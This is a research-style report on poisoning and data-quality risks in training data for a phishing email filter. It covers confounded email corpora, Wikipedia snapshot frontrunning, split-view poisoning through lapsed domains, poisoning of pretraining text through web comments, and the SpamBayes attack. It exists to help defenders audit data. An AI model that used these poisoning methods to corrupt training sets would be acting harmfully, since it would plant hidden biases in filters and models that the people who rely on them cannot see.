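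Dataset cards vary in a similar way. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* analysed all 7,433 documented datasets then on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded, 86% had cards with every section that the Hugging Face community suggests, and completeness varied markedly with popularity. The hub is much larger now, so that share may have changed. A filled-in section can also be wrong, and anyone who copies a popular dataset can copy its card. The company should therefore treat a full card as a list of claims to check, and an empty one as a reason to look for another source or contact the uploader.

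A licence error is weak evidence that someone has poisoned the data. Suppose the hub page allows anyone to use the 40,000 messages commercially, but the original authors allowed only research. The company then has a legal problem, but every message and label may be unchanged. An attacker could also copy the correct licence into a poisoned look-alike. The error does show that somebody entered the licence without checking the original, or lost it when copying the dataset. The same person may have been just as careless with the record of who labelled the messages.

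A missing licence is therefore a good reason to trace the dataset further back, and the search often finds the licence. The Data Provenance Initiative worked backwards from the hosting sites and reduced the share of datasets with an unspecified licence from more than 70% to about 30%, according to MIT News. The same search can lead the company to the original collection, where it may find out who gathered the emails and how they labelled them, and may find an older copy to compare with the hub's.

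## Choosing public email collections for a phishing filter

Phishing datasets on hubs often come from one of a few old email collections. Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, reviewed 100 papers on phishing email detection and found that the vast majority tested their methods on the same eight datasets, most of which contain mail from before 2010. The invented company's 40,000 hub messages may well come from the same collections.

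### What the collections contain

| Collection | Who gathered it, and when | Contents | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | A US regulator published the mail of 158 employees while investigating the energy company; mostly from around 2000 | Business mail without labels | 517,401 |
| Nazario | Jose Nazario, a security researcher, from the mid-2000s on | Phishing only | 11,527 |
| SpamAssassin | The makers of the spam filter of that name, 2002–2006 | Spam and legitimate mail | 6,047 |
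| TREC | Organisers of spam-filter tests at the Text Retrieval Conference, 2005, 2006 and 2007 | Spam and legitimate mail | 92,189; 37,822; 75,419 |
| CEAS | Organisers of a live spam-filter contest at an anti-spam conference, 2008 | Spam and legitimate mail | 137,701 |

*MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) lists the same sizes except for CEAS, which it puts at 39,154 messages, the size of a shortened copy. For *Curated Datasets and Feature Analysis for Phishing Email Detection with Machine Learning* (2024), Champa, Rabbi and Zibran decoded 137,701 CEAS messages and kept 39,154. They report removing 70,100 duplicates and 1,217 faulty messages, which leaves 27,230 unaccounted for. They kept only English mail, so some of those may have been in other languages.

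None of these collections came with labels that separate phishing from legitimate mail. People who merge them usually count all Enron mail as legitimate, and all Nazario mail and all spam in the other three as phishing. Most spam isn't phishing, though Mendes and colleagues justify using spam collections by saying that phishing is a type of spam. For example, Pajola and colleagues reprint a SpamAssassin message offering a holiday package and a free Pentium PC, which is a nuisance but not obviously an attempt to steal a password. A filter trained to classify such messages as phishing may quarantine newsletters.

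A collection's name can also be misleading. The "Enron" file that Champa and colleagues released contains 13,976 scam messages, although the original Enron corpus has no messages labelled as phishing. They probably started from Enron-Spam, a separate collection that mixes mail from Enron employees with spam from elsewhere. The 2005 TREC set also took much of its legitimate mail from Enron, so merging it with the "Enron" file can produce duplicate messages.

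### Why people still use them

Companies rarely publish their email. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, attribute this to privacy concerns, operational sensitivity and institutional restrictions. Enron's email became public only because of an investigation, and no comparable archive has replaced it.

Phishing emails are much easier to obtain than legitimate ones. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) used 13 months of phishing emails obtained through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. There were 3.8 million emails, of which 2.9 million remained after duplicates and incomplete messages were removed. A company with access to such a feed would still need legitimate mail from the same period to train its filter.

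Researchers also choose collections partly out of habit. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, had already noted a "clear affinity" for Nazario, SpamAssassin and Enron. These old sets are free, and using them lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones. Pajola and colleagues report that one alternative had shrunk to fewer than a dozen emails, another charges for most of its contents, and a third changes continuously, so nobody can repeat a test on it exactly.

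### One chain of reuse

At least three parties handled Nazario's phishing emails before they reached recent research. First, Champa, Rabbi and Zibran (2024), in *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection*, took 1,939 of his messages from 2015 to 2022 and kept 1,565 after removing duplicates and one faulty message. Their version has six fields: sender, receiver, date, subject, body and links. It lacks the original formatting and the headers that recorded which servers had passed each message on, so someone who doubts a label can't use those headers to check where the message came from.

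They also made a balanced set, Nazario-5, by adding 1,500 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, CEAS and the three TREC sets. They write that they drew 600 from each of the five sources, but the total implies 300. They published both versions with nine other files as *Phishing Email Curated Datasets*. The dataset page includes a hash for each file and a request to cite the two papers. File names such as CEAS_08 identify the original collections, but readers have to open the papers to learn how the team chose and cleaned the messages and where the legitimate half of Nazario-5 came from.

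A merged file, *phishing email dataset*, followed on Kaggle. Its card lists 39,595 legitimate and 42,891 spam emails. Six of the files from Champa and colleagues (Ling, Enron, SpamAssassin, CEAS, Nigerian Fraud and the phishing-only Nazario file) total 39,595 legitimate and 42,890 scam messages, so the merged file was almost certainly built from them. The merge makes the labels less clear, because the title refers to phishing while the card counts spam. Two of the six files contain only a subject and a body, so those are the only fields that all 82,486 messages share.

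The last paper in this chain, *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026), uses 3,000 emails from the Kaggle file and the SpamAssassin archive. It cites the Kaggle page for Nazario's emails, not his archive. A language model filled in missing links and attachment names, so a link in the enriched data may be made up. The model also wrote six new versions of each email.

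One "phishing" email attributed to Nazario's collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Toth and colleagues noticed the error because one of the two models they tested classified every version of the email differently from its label. They corrected the original and its six variants before publishing the data. It is unclear whether Nazario had filed the message as phishing or it got in later. Other users of the Kaggle file may still have the error.

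*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* uses 82,255 emails from six public collections, which the first section gave as an example of a typical training set. This set may belong to the same family as the Kaggle file, since it has only 231 fewer emails and an almost identical share of phishing.

### Learning the source instead of the fraud

Merging email collections can spoil a dataset even if every label is correct, because an email's source may predict its label (source-label confounding). Suppose all the legitimate mail in the company's hub dataset came from Enron around 2000, and all the phishing came from Nazario's inbox years later. The filter could tell them apart by the names of Enron's staff, the dates or the way each archive stored its text, and so bring its training loss close to zero without learning what a fraudulent request looks like.

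In some real training sets, an email's date is almost enough to tell whether it is phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) fine-tuned models on 2,500 Nazario emails from 2015 or later and 2,500 Enron emails. In Nazario-5, the phishing emails are from 2015 to 2022 and the legitimate ones are from 2002 to 2008. Champa and colleagues gave their classifiers every field, including the date, and one scored 100%. They took perfect scores as a sign of the data's quality, but a rule that labeled every email after 2010 as phishing would also have scored 100% if the dates were accurate.

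In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) measured how recognisable the sources are. They trained two simple classifiers to identify which of six collections an email came from, and the classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time. That alone doesn't prove that phishing filters use the source, since emails from a linguists' mailing list and an energy company naturally cover different topics. But when the researchers inspected and masked the words their phishing models relied on, they found collection markers and date fragments as well as signs of phishing.

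Source-label confounding involves no attacker, and deleting wrong labels doesn't fix it because every label may be correct. It can still hide poisoning in several ways. A filter will have high clean accuracy on a test set drawn from the same merge whether or not it has learned anything about fraud. A search for words that predict one label suspiciously well should expose a crude trigger, but in a confounded dataset it also turns up hundreds of harmless names, years and mailing-list footers. And 250 fake payroll notices that share a style and all carry the label "legitimate" look like one more small collection that somebody merged in.

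Confounding can also help a phisher who has not poisoned any data. If the filter treats a certain kind of footer as proof that a message is legitimate, a phishing message with that footer may get through. The result resembles a backdoor, but a filter trained on unpoisoned copies of the same collections would also let the message through.

The company can look for the problem by counting the labels within each source. A source with only one label is a warning sign. It can also train on all sources but one and test on the remaining one. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan did this with their six collections and got F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.90. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing, with recall, the share of phishing messages that the filter flags:

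F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

### Measured errors and losses in accuracy

The most detailed count of bad items concerns phishing websites. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) applied the same cleaning procedure to two earlier website datasets and to their own. A program removed pages with no content or with titles such as "404 Not Found", then grouped similar pages. A person inspected one page from each group and kept or rejected its near neighbours with it. This took about an hour per dataset.

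| Dataset | Phishing pages rejected | Legitimate pages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aljofey and colleagues | 65.5% | 35.6% |
| Crawling2024 | 43.8% | 14.6% |
| PhreshPhish | 0.97% | 0.2% |

These rates count rejected pages, which are not always mislabelled. Of the 17,882 phishing pages rejected from the first dataset, 12,715 had bad titles, often because the host had removed the page before the collector's program arrived. A model trained on them learns to classify error messages as phishing. The comparison also favours PhreshPhish, which had already been through the same cleaning, as Dalton and colleagues acknowledge. They print a rate of 0.02% for its legitimate pages, but their counts give 0.2%. Even so, the error pages are a serious fault in the older sets.

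Attackers cause some of these errors. Phishing sites often show a harmless page to visitors that look like automated collectors, and the collector then labels that page as phishing. Dalton and colleagues warn that training on such pages can poison a model, even though the attackers are probably only trying to avoid discovery.

These rates cannot be carried over to emails, which do not vanish like web pages. The evidence on email consists mainly of single mislabelled messages and of filters that perform poorly on collections they were not trained on. Pajola and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each of eight datasets and tested them on all eight. A logistic regression model, a simple classifier based on word counts, scored an F1 of 0.98 when trained and tested on CEAS, but its score fell by 0.51 on average on the other sets. DistilBERT, the small language model from the first section,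 lost only 0.14 on average when trained on TREC, partly because it scored 0.98 on Enron, whose mail overlaps with TREC's.

One set of results looks very much like source-label confounding. The Chataut dataset, released in 2024, has 24,583 emails, about 80% of them phishing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 1.00 when trained and tested on it, but 0.72 on CEAS, 0.64 on Enron, 0.28 on Ling and 0.45 on SpamAssassin. A filter that marked every message as phishing would score 0.72, 0.64, 0.27 and 0.45 on those collections, since its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the share of phishing in each. DistilBERT's scores were almost the same as the random forest's. The models had apparently learned to recognise Chataut's legitimate mail and treated nearly everything else as phishing. Pajola and colleagues suspect that Chataut differs substantially from the other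 datasets or has labelling errors.

Toth and colleagues used a language model to write 16,616 new emails in three languages, half of them phishing. They report that classical methods trained on the old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on this set. The new emails differ from the old ones in age, language and authorship, so the loss can't be attributed to machine-written phishing alone. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier model that was trained only on classic phishing and legitimate mail and still reached an F1 of 91% on 333 generated phishing emails. The test was small and covered one kind of attack, but it suggests that old data can sometimes be useful against new phishing.

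### What newer collections change

In 2025, Mendes and colleagues released MeAJOR, which merges Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and the three TREC sets and contains 135,894 emails after cleaning. Each row records its source, date and language, so a team can run the checks for confounding described above or remove a collection that proves bad. But the emails are no newer than those in the original collections. About 93% of the 220,932 messages merged came from TREC, with their spam labelled as phishing. Mendes and colleagues cite one user's Kaggle uploads as their source for the TREC sets, but the source column records only the collection, not the Kaggle account. Their best F1 of 98.34% comes from a test on the same merged data, so it is weak evidence of performance on new mail.

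NEST-Phish addresses the confounding directly. Winokur and colleagues used ChatGPT to write emails for an invented energy company, mostly in pairs of one legitimate and one phishing message on the same subject and in a similar tone, so a filter can't separate a pair by topic or decade. Thirty participants classified 82.1% of the emails correctly but mistook a quarter of the phishing for legitimate mail. A random forest using only the text reached 95.9%, which may mean that the generated phishing contains patterns of wording that a program can detect but people miss. The set has only 146 emails, far too few to train on, but it could serve as an extra test. It isn't fully independent of Enron, because some of the legitimate examples that guided the writing were based on Enron mail.

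### A public merge, an own sample or synthetic mail

A public merged set is the cheapest way to get tens of thousands of messages, and it lets other people repeat the results. The company should prefer a set that lists each message's source and original date, and avoid sources whose messages are all phishing or all legitimate. The company would still depend on everyone who uploaded or re-uploaded the data, and on legitimate mail that is many years old.

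A sample that a company labels from its own mail matches what the filter will see. The company needn't publish it, which removes the main obstacle to sharing business mail, but would still have to respect employees' privacy. Participants in the NEST-Phish study needed about 65 minutes for 172 emails, including training, so one person could label 800 in around five hours. If 400 of those were phishing and the filter caught 90% of them, the measured catch rate would be accurate to about three percentage points. Because the study's participants missed so much phishing, annotators should see the full headers and be able to ask the supposed sender. For *SpaPhish* (2026), a Spanish collection annotated for persuasion tactics, three people labelled each message independently and justified their choices in writing, which makes disputed labels easier to review later.

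Such a sample should also reflect how rare phishing is. Dalton and colleagues set their best website detector to catch 90% of phishing. When 24% of the pages were phishing, 97% of its alarms were correct, but this fell to 9% when only 0.05% of the pages were phishing. Many public email sets are about half phishing, so testing on them hides this problem.

A team can generate synthetic versions of the kinds of messages it lacks, such as emails in Italian or legitimate counterparts to known phishing, without exposing anyone's correspondence. But the filter can learn from flaws in the generator's output. In tests by Toth and colleagues, two of three models often left placeholders where a link belonged. If the generator starts from public emails, it can also multiply their errors, as it did with the inquiry from MIT.

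For the hypothetical company, a sample of its own mail is worth making first, and the company should test the filter on that sample before training on any of it. If the filter does well on the hub's test messages but badly on the company's, the company should first replace the old legitimate mail in the training data. Synthetic pairs can then fill specific gaps.

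## Using Wikipedia and other web snapshots

Wikipedia text reaches the invented company's filter only through the filter's pretrained language model. Someone who altered articles before the model's developer copied them could have influenced the filter, though far less directly than an uploader who controls labelled messages.

### From the live article to the language model

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, instead publishes dumps, which are files containing the text of every article as it stood on about a given date. Other people clean the dumps and often upload the results to dataset hubs. Developers train language models on either version.

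The dumps need cleaning because they contain wikitext, the markup editors write in. Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020) explain that the page a reader sees also includes material from templates, which the software inserts when it displays the article. A cleaned copy may lack this material. The usual tool for turning old wikitext into web pages also mishandles templates in past versions, so a reconstructed article may differ from what readers saw at the time. A mismatch between a cleaned copy and the live article is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

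Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, publishes a cleaned copy of the English and French Wikipedias on Kaggle and updated it in May 2026. It can be hard to tell how old the text is in other copies. In *structured wikipedia*, a dataset on Hugging Face, the row for a spring in Azerbaijan has dates from October 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, and a user has to work out which one applies to the text.

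The original dump may be gone by the time somebody wants to compare a copy with it. The Wikimedia Foundation deletes its dumps after about six months, according to the description of the foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, a set of old files that researchers re-uploaded. Few people may look closely even while a dump is available. In September 2025, one file of the English dump grew to about 75 gigabytes, roughly three times its usual size, because of what seemed to be a technical fault. One user of Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, guessed that 99% of users had not noticed. A few poisoned articles would be much harder to spot than 50 extra gigabytes.

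The effect of an altered article depends partly on Wikipedia's share of the training text. Carlini and colleagues put that share at over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, and at 1.5% of the Pile, a later and larger dataset. DistilBERT, the small model from the first section, learned from the same text as BERT. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, are from Wikipedia. A company that fine-tunes a small, older model therefore depends on Wikipedia much more than one that uses a recent large model.

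### Why a reverted edit can survive in a dump

Volunteers undo most obvious vandalism quickly, but only on the live page. Suppose someone inserts a false sentence into an article, the dump program copies the article ten minutes later, and a volunteer removes the sentence ten minutes after that. The live article and the next dump are correct, but nobody goes back to correct the earlier dump or any cleaned copies and models that people make from it.

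A snapshot can capture a malicious edit by chance before anyone corrects it. In frontrunning, an attacker does this deliberately by making a short-lived edit just before a predictable snapshot. The attack requires that outsiders can edit the source, that the attacker can predict when the snapshot will reach a particular article, that the edit survives until then, and that the dataset's publisher leaves later corrections out of the snapshot.

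### How much of Wikipedia was open to frontrunning

Carlini and colleagues estimated the risk without making any edits. In 2022, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, in a fixed order, over nearly a day. The researchers used public edit records to work out roughly when Wikimedia had copied each article for earlier snapshots. Their predictions for the next snapshot were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes.

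"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how long bad Wikipedia edits last. It takes all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identifies reversions by searching the editors' comments for words that usually mark one. It assumes that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and measures the time between the two. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

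They then combined the two results for all N articles:

A = (1/N) × Σ bᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)

Here bᵢ is 1 if an edit to article i would certainly have come before the snapshot and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the probability that someone would have reverted the edit before the snapshot. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot but more likely to have been reverted by then. At the best compromise, A was 6.5%. This is well below 32% because the researchers didn't know exactly when each article was copied, so they cautiously counted an edit only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest.

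The 6.5% figure is better read as the success rate of attempted edits. Someone who tried once on each of 100 articles would get six or seven altered versions into the dump. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes 6.5% of English Wikipedia as "modifiable", which could suggest that an attacker can rewrite that much of the encyclopedia. To do so, the attacker would have to try to edit every article, and Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on editing speed and IP address blocks would probably prevent this.

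A careful attacker could also have a higher success rate. The estimate assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could try again after a reversion. It is also based on edits that someone reverted. A plausible false sentence might last for months, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to predict when the snapshot would be taken.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found a higher estimate than for English in 22 of them. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the copying times easier to predict. For some of the smallest, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the very low estimates may only reflect the method, because rare edits leave the copying times uncertain. Training data for these other languages also tends to rely more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, for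 example, was trained entirely on the Wikipedias of 104 languages.

### Split-view poisoning

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and every user downloads the content separately. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what an address returns after the dataset's curator has looked at it. The attack works only if the attacker controls some of the listed addresses and users don't check that their downloads match what the curator saw. The attacker doesn't need to predict when users will download the content, because the altered version can stay in place for every later download.

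An attacker can gain control of an address by buying a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked for such domains in ten image datasets in 2022 and ranked those for sale by the number of images per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Another version of their paper gives the same percentages for $10,000, so the budget is less certain than the percentages. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

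People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error message to every request for an image, and in six months logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

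These percentages can't be transferred to text because they depend on how many images each domain hosted and what the domains cost in August 2022. Most text datasets also contain the text itself. A Wikipedia dump or a phishing dataset on a hub can be poisoned before publication, but buying a domain afterwards doesn't change the file. The method does apply to text datasets that list only addresses, such as collections of news links, or only the identifiers of social media posts.

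### A list of phishing addresses

Lists of phishing sites are especially vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose the invented company wants its filter to read the web pages that emails link to. It obtains a list of 1,000 addresses, which the list's makers checked on Monday, labelling 500 as phishing and 500 as legitimate. The company's program fetches the pages on Thursday.

| Label on Monday | Page on Thursday | What the filter may learn |
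|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The host's notice that it has removed the page | Error messages are phishing |
| Phishing | Genuine help text that the phisher copied from a bank | The bank's own wording is phishing |
| Legitimate | A fake login page from the new owner of a lapsed domain | Such login pages are safe |
| Legitimate | The same shop with new prices | Nothing wrong |

The removal notices, like the error pages that Dalton and colleagues found, appear without an attacker and are probably the most common problem. If hosts had removed 300 of the 500 phishing pages by Thursday, 60% of the phishing examples would be removal notices.

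A deliberate attack would cost less here than with images, because phishers already control the addresses of their own pages. They can put any text they like under the label "phishing", though they can't change the label itself. Filling the pages with a bank's genuine text could make the filter quarantine that bank's mail. Getting phishing text labelled as legitimate would be harder, because an attacker would have to take over an address that the list's makers had judged harmless.

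The company can avoid most of this by using a list whose makers saved each page when they labelled it. If it labels addresses itself, it should save each page then and train on that copy. An outside web archive is a weaker substitute because its owner could alter the copies. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, reported that the English Wikipedia had deprecated the archiving site archive.today, partly because of altered content.

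### Defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues recommend defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item along with its address. Users then discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This excludes every item that has been altered, even harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have reduced the dataset to a third of its size, mostly because of changes such as resizing. Web pages would probably match even less often, since a new date or advertisement changes the hash.

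One way Wikimedia could hinder frontrunning is to copy articles into its dumps in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when a particular article will be copied. If copying takes 24 hours and vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to revert, the researchers calculate that this would protect about 90% of articles. The average is a rough guide, since half of all reversions came within about five minutes and around a tenth took more than a day. An edit to a rarely visited article could still last long enough to be copied.

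The other change is to delay each dump and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Users would get slightly older text, and Wikimedia would have to decide whose corrections to accept. If it accepted everyone's, an attacker could use the delay to delete good text.

Neither change stops edits that nobody has a reason to revert. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates who add sourced material that follows Wikipedia's rules. Gnauck belongs to the group. The researchers trained a small language model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the advocates' edits.

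The experiment is a weak guide to how the edits would affect an ordinary language model, because the 125 edits made up half the passages in this round of training but would be a minute fraction of a full training set. Brazilek and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell its users. The edits were not poison, but a patient attacker could follow the same rules and cite real sources chosen to mislead.

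### What maintainers have adopted

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets, six began to include hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The hashes for LAION-400M, one of the six, are optional too, which the researchers attribute to people preferring an accurate model to a secure one. Three new datasets appeared without hashes after the paper was public. A reviewer of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it.

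Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed its dumps, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish new files and stop the mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The stated advantage of the new files is stability, and the decision does not randomize the order or add a delay for corrections. The old system still produces one widely used file of article text.

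According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), the new files come from a central table of Wikipedia's content. Carlini and colleagues measured a different process, so their 6.5% can't be applied to these files, which may be easier or harder to frontrun. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes publishing SHA-256 hashes with the files, which can reveal a damaged download but not a vandalised article.

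A team that trains directly on Wikipedia text can add the delay itself. Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly table of every edit that marks those later reverted. The team could take a month-old dump, look up each article's version in the table, and drop any version that editors have since reverted. This would also remove some good text that lost an editing dispute. The invented company starts from a finished model, so it can only ask the developer which dump they used and whether they checked it this way.

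### Comments in web crawls

Most text in large training sets comes from web crawls, which copy pages from millions of sites. Common Crawl, a widely used public collection, has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors to remove bad text. Outsiders can add text to many of these sites through comment sections, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a training set. They took 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and replaced existing comments with their own text in a local copy, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the edited pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

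Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that the attacker posts on every page with comments, which no one is likely to manage. But an attacker can skip pages without comments, and about 4% of attempts on the remaining pages would succeed. At that rate, altering 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments, provided the sites published them and the crawler copied the pages. Advertisements are useless for this purpose because their text does not appear in the crawled copy.

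Fine-tuning may weaken the effect of poisoned text that reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues trained models of several sizes on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, about the size of DistilBERT, kept around 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. They did not test a classifier, and fine-tuning on phishing labels could remove a larger or smaller share of the bias.

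### Errors in small-language Wikipedias

A Wikipedia can be full of bad text without anyone attacking it. In August 2020, a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written many thousands of articles on the Scots Wikipedia. Much of the text was English with altered spellings and words taken from a dictionary. The teenager had meant to help. There were few fluent editors to object, so the articles stayed up for years and entered one dump after another without anyone timing the edits. Other small Wikipedias contain uncorrected machine translations.

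Neither a delay of a day or a month nor a hash would have kept these articles out. A list of reverted edits would also have missed them, because nobody had reverted them. A model trained on them learns inaccurate Scots. If a company used that model to filter mail in Scots, it might treat a genuine message as unusual because a fluent speaker had written it.

Other web datasets have the same problem as Wikipedia. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people read samples from 205 single-language or language-pair datasets in five large public collections, most of them taken from the web. At least 15 of the datasets contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Some datasets carried the wrong language label. The worst problems were in languages with little text online, where developers have few alternatives.

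The readers often spotted these faults even in languages they didn't speak well, because menu items and text in the wrong language are easy to recognise. Fake Scots is harder to spot because it looks right to an outsider. Before the invented company filters mail in a small language, it should ask a fluent speaker to read a random sample of the training text, and it should test the filter on genuine messages in that language.

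## Using social media posts and user reports

In the invented company's 6,000 staff reports and 4,000 social media posts, people other than the developers often supply the label as well as the text. An employee who presses "report phishing" labels the message, and a program may treat the hashtag on a post as a label. Labels inferred from such signals are weak labels. They cost little because no annotator reads the messages, but an attacker who can produce the signal can choose the label.

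### Hashtags, emoticons and votes

Developers of sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, have long used emoticons as labels. A program labels posts with a smiling face as positive and posts with a sad face as negative, then deletes the faces so that the classifier has to learn from the words. The method mislabels sarcastic posts such as "Great, my account is locked again :)", which it counts as positive. Hashtags such as #happy can be used the same way and have the same weakness.

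Suppose the company labels posts with the hashtag #phishing as phishing and all other posts about email as legitimate. An attacker could try to make the filter quarantine a bank's mail by posting the bank's genuine wording with the hashtag, or get phishing text labelled as legitimate by posting it without the hashtag. The company could prevent the second attack by collecting only posts with the hashtag and taking its legitimate mail from elsewhere. But the filter might then learn that anything written like a social media post is phishing, which is the same source-label confounding found in merged email collections.

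Votes can decide which texts enter a training set. To train its 2019 language model GPT-2, OpenAI built WebText, a dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only links with at least three karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. OpenAI used this score as an easily collected sign of quality, but anyone with a few accounts could have reached three karma. WebText was also open to split-view poisoning, because a page's owner could have changed it after the votes.

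It is unclear how much votes matter in current training data. In Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*, Mateusz Łabuz of the University of Hamburg suggests that AI systems may use Reddit's votes to estimate a post's value and authenticity, but offers no evidence. According to the article, Reddit has signed agreements letting Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts.

### Poisoning SpamBayes with correctly labelled spam

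An attacker can do damage even without influencing how emails are labelled. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email enters the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attacker aims to make the filter block legitimate mail.

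SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) ÷ (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

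In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a supplier's name that occurs in 20 legitimate emails and no spam has a score of 0. If the attacker adds 101 spam emails that contain the name, its score rises to 0.83. If those emails also contain a common word that already occurs in 1,000 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, that word's score rises only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through names and other less common words, which often help the filter recognise ordinary business mail.

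Nelson and colleagues tested this on the 2005 TREC collection, using 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. They filled each attack email with the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of newsgroup posts. With 101 such emails, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Using words from an English dictionary was less effective because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

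The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. At 2%, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a simple check of message length would probably have exposed them.

A more focused version of the attack blocks one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. The researchers added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000 and repeated the test for 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

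The researchers also tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if it causes too many extra errors. It caught every dictionary-style attack email they tested and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the focused attack emails, because the message those emails were meant to block had not arrived yet and so wasn't among the test messages.

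The 36% figure doesn't apply to the company's filter, because a model such as DistilBERT doesn't keep a separate score for each word. But the company also retrains on messages that strangers send to its staff. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could get emails labelled as legitimate might do more harm by letting spam through to the inbox.

### False "not spam" reports

Spammers can try to get their messages labeled as legitimate by pressing the "not spam" button themselves. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard defines a "not-spam" report for messages that a mail system or a user has wrongly marked as spam. If a provider retrains its filter on these reports, a false one can teach the filter to treat a spam message as legitimate.

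Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer and several of his companies, accusing them of manipulating its filters by using phony webmail accounts to mark their messages as "not spam".

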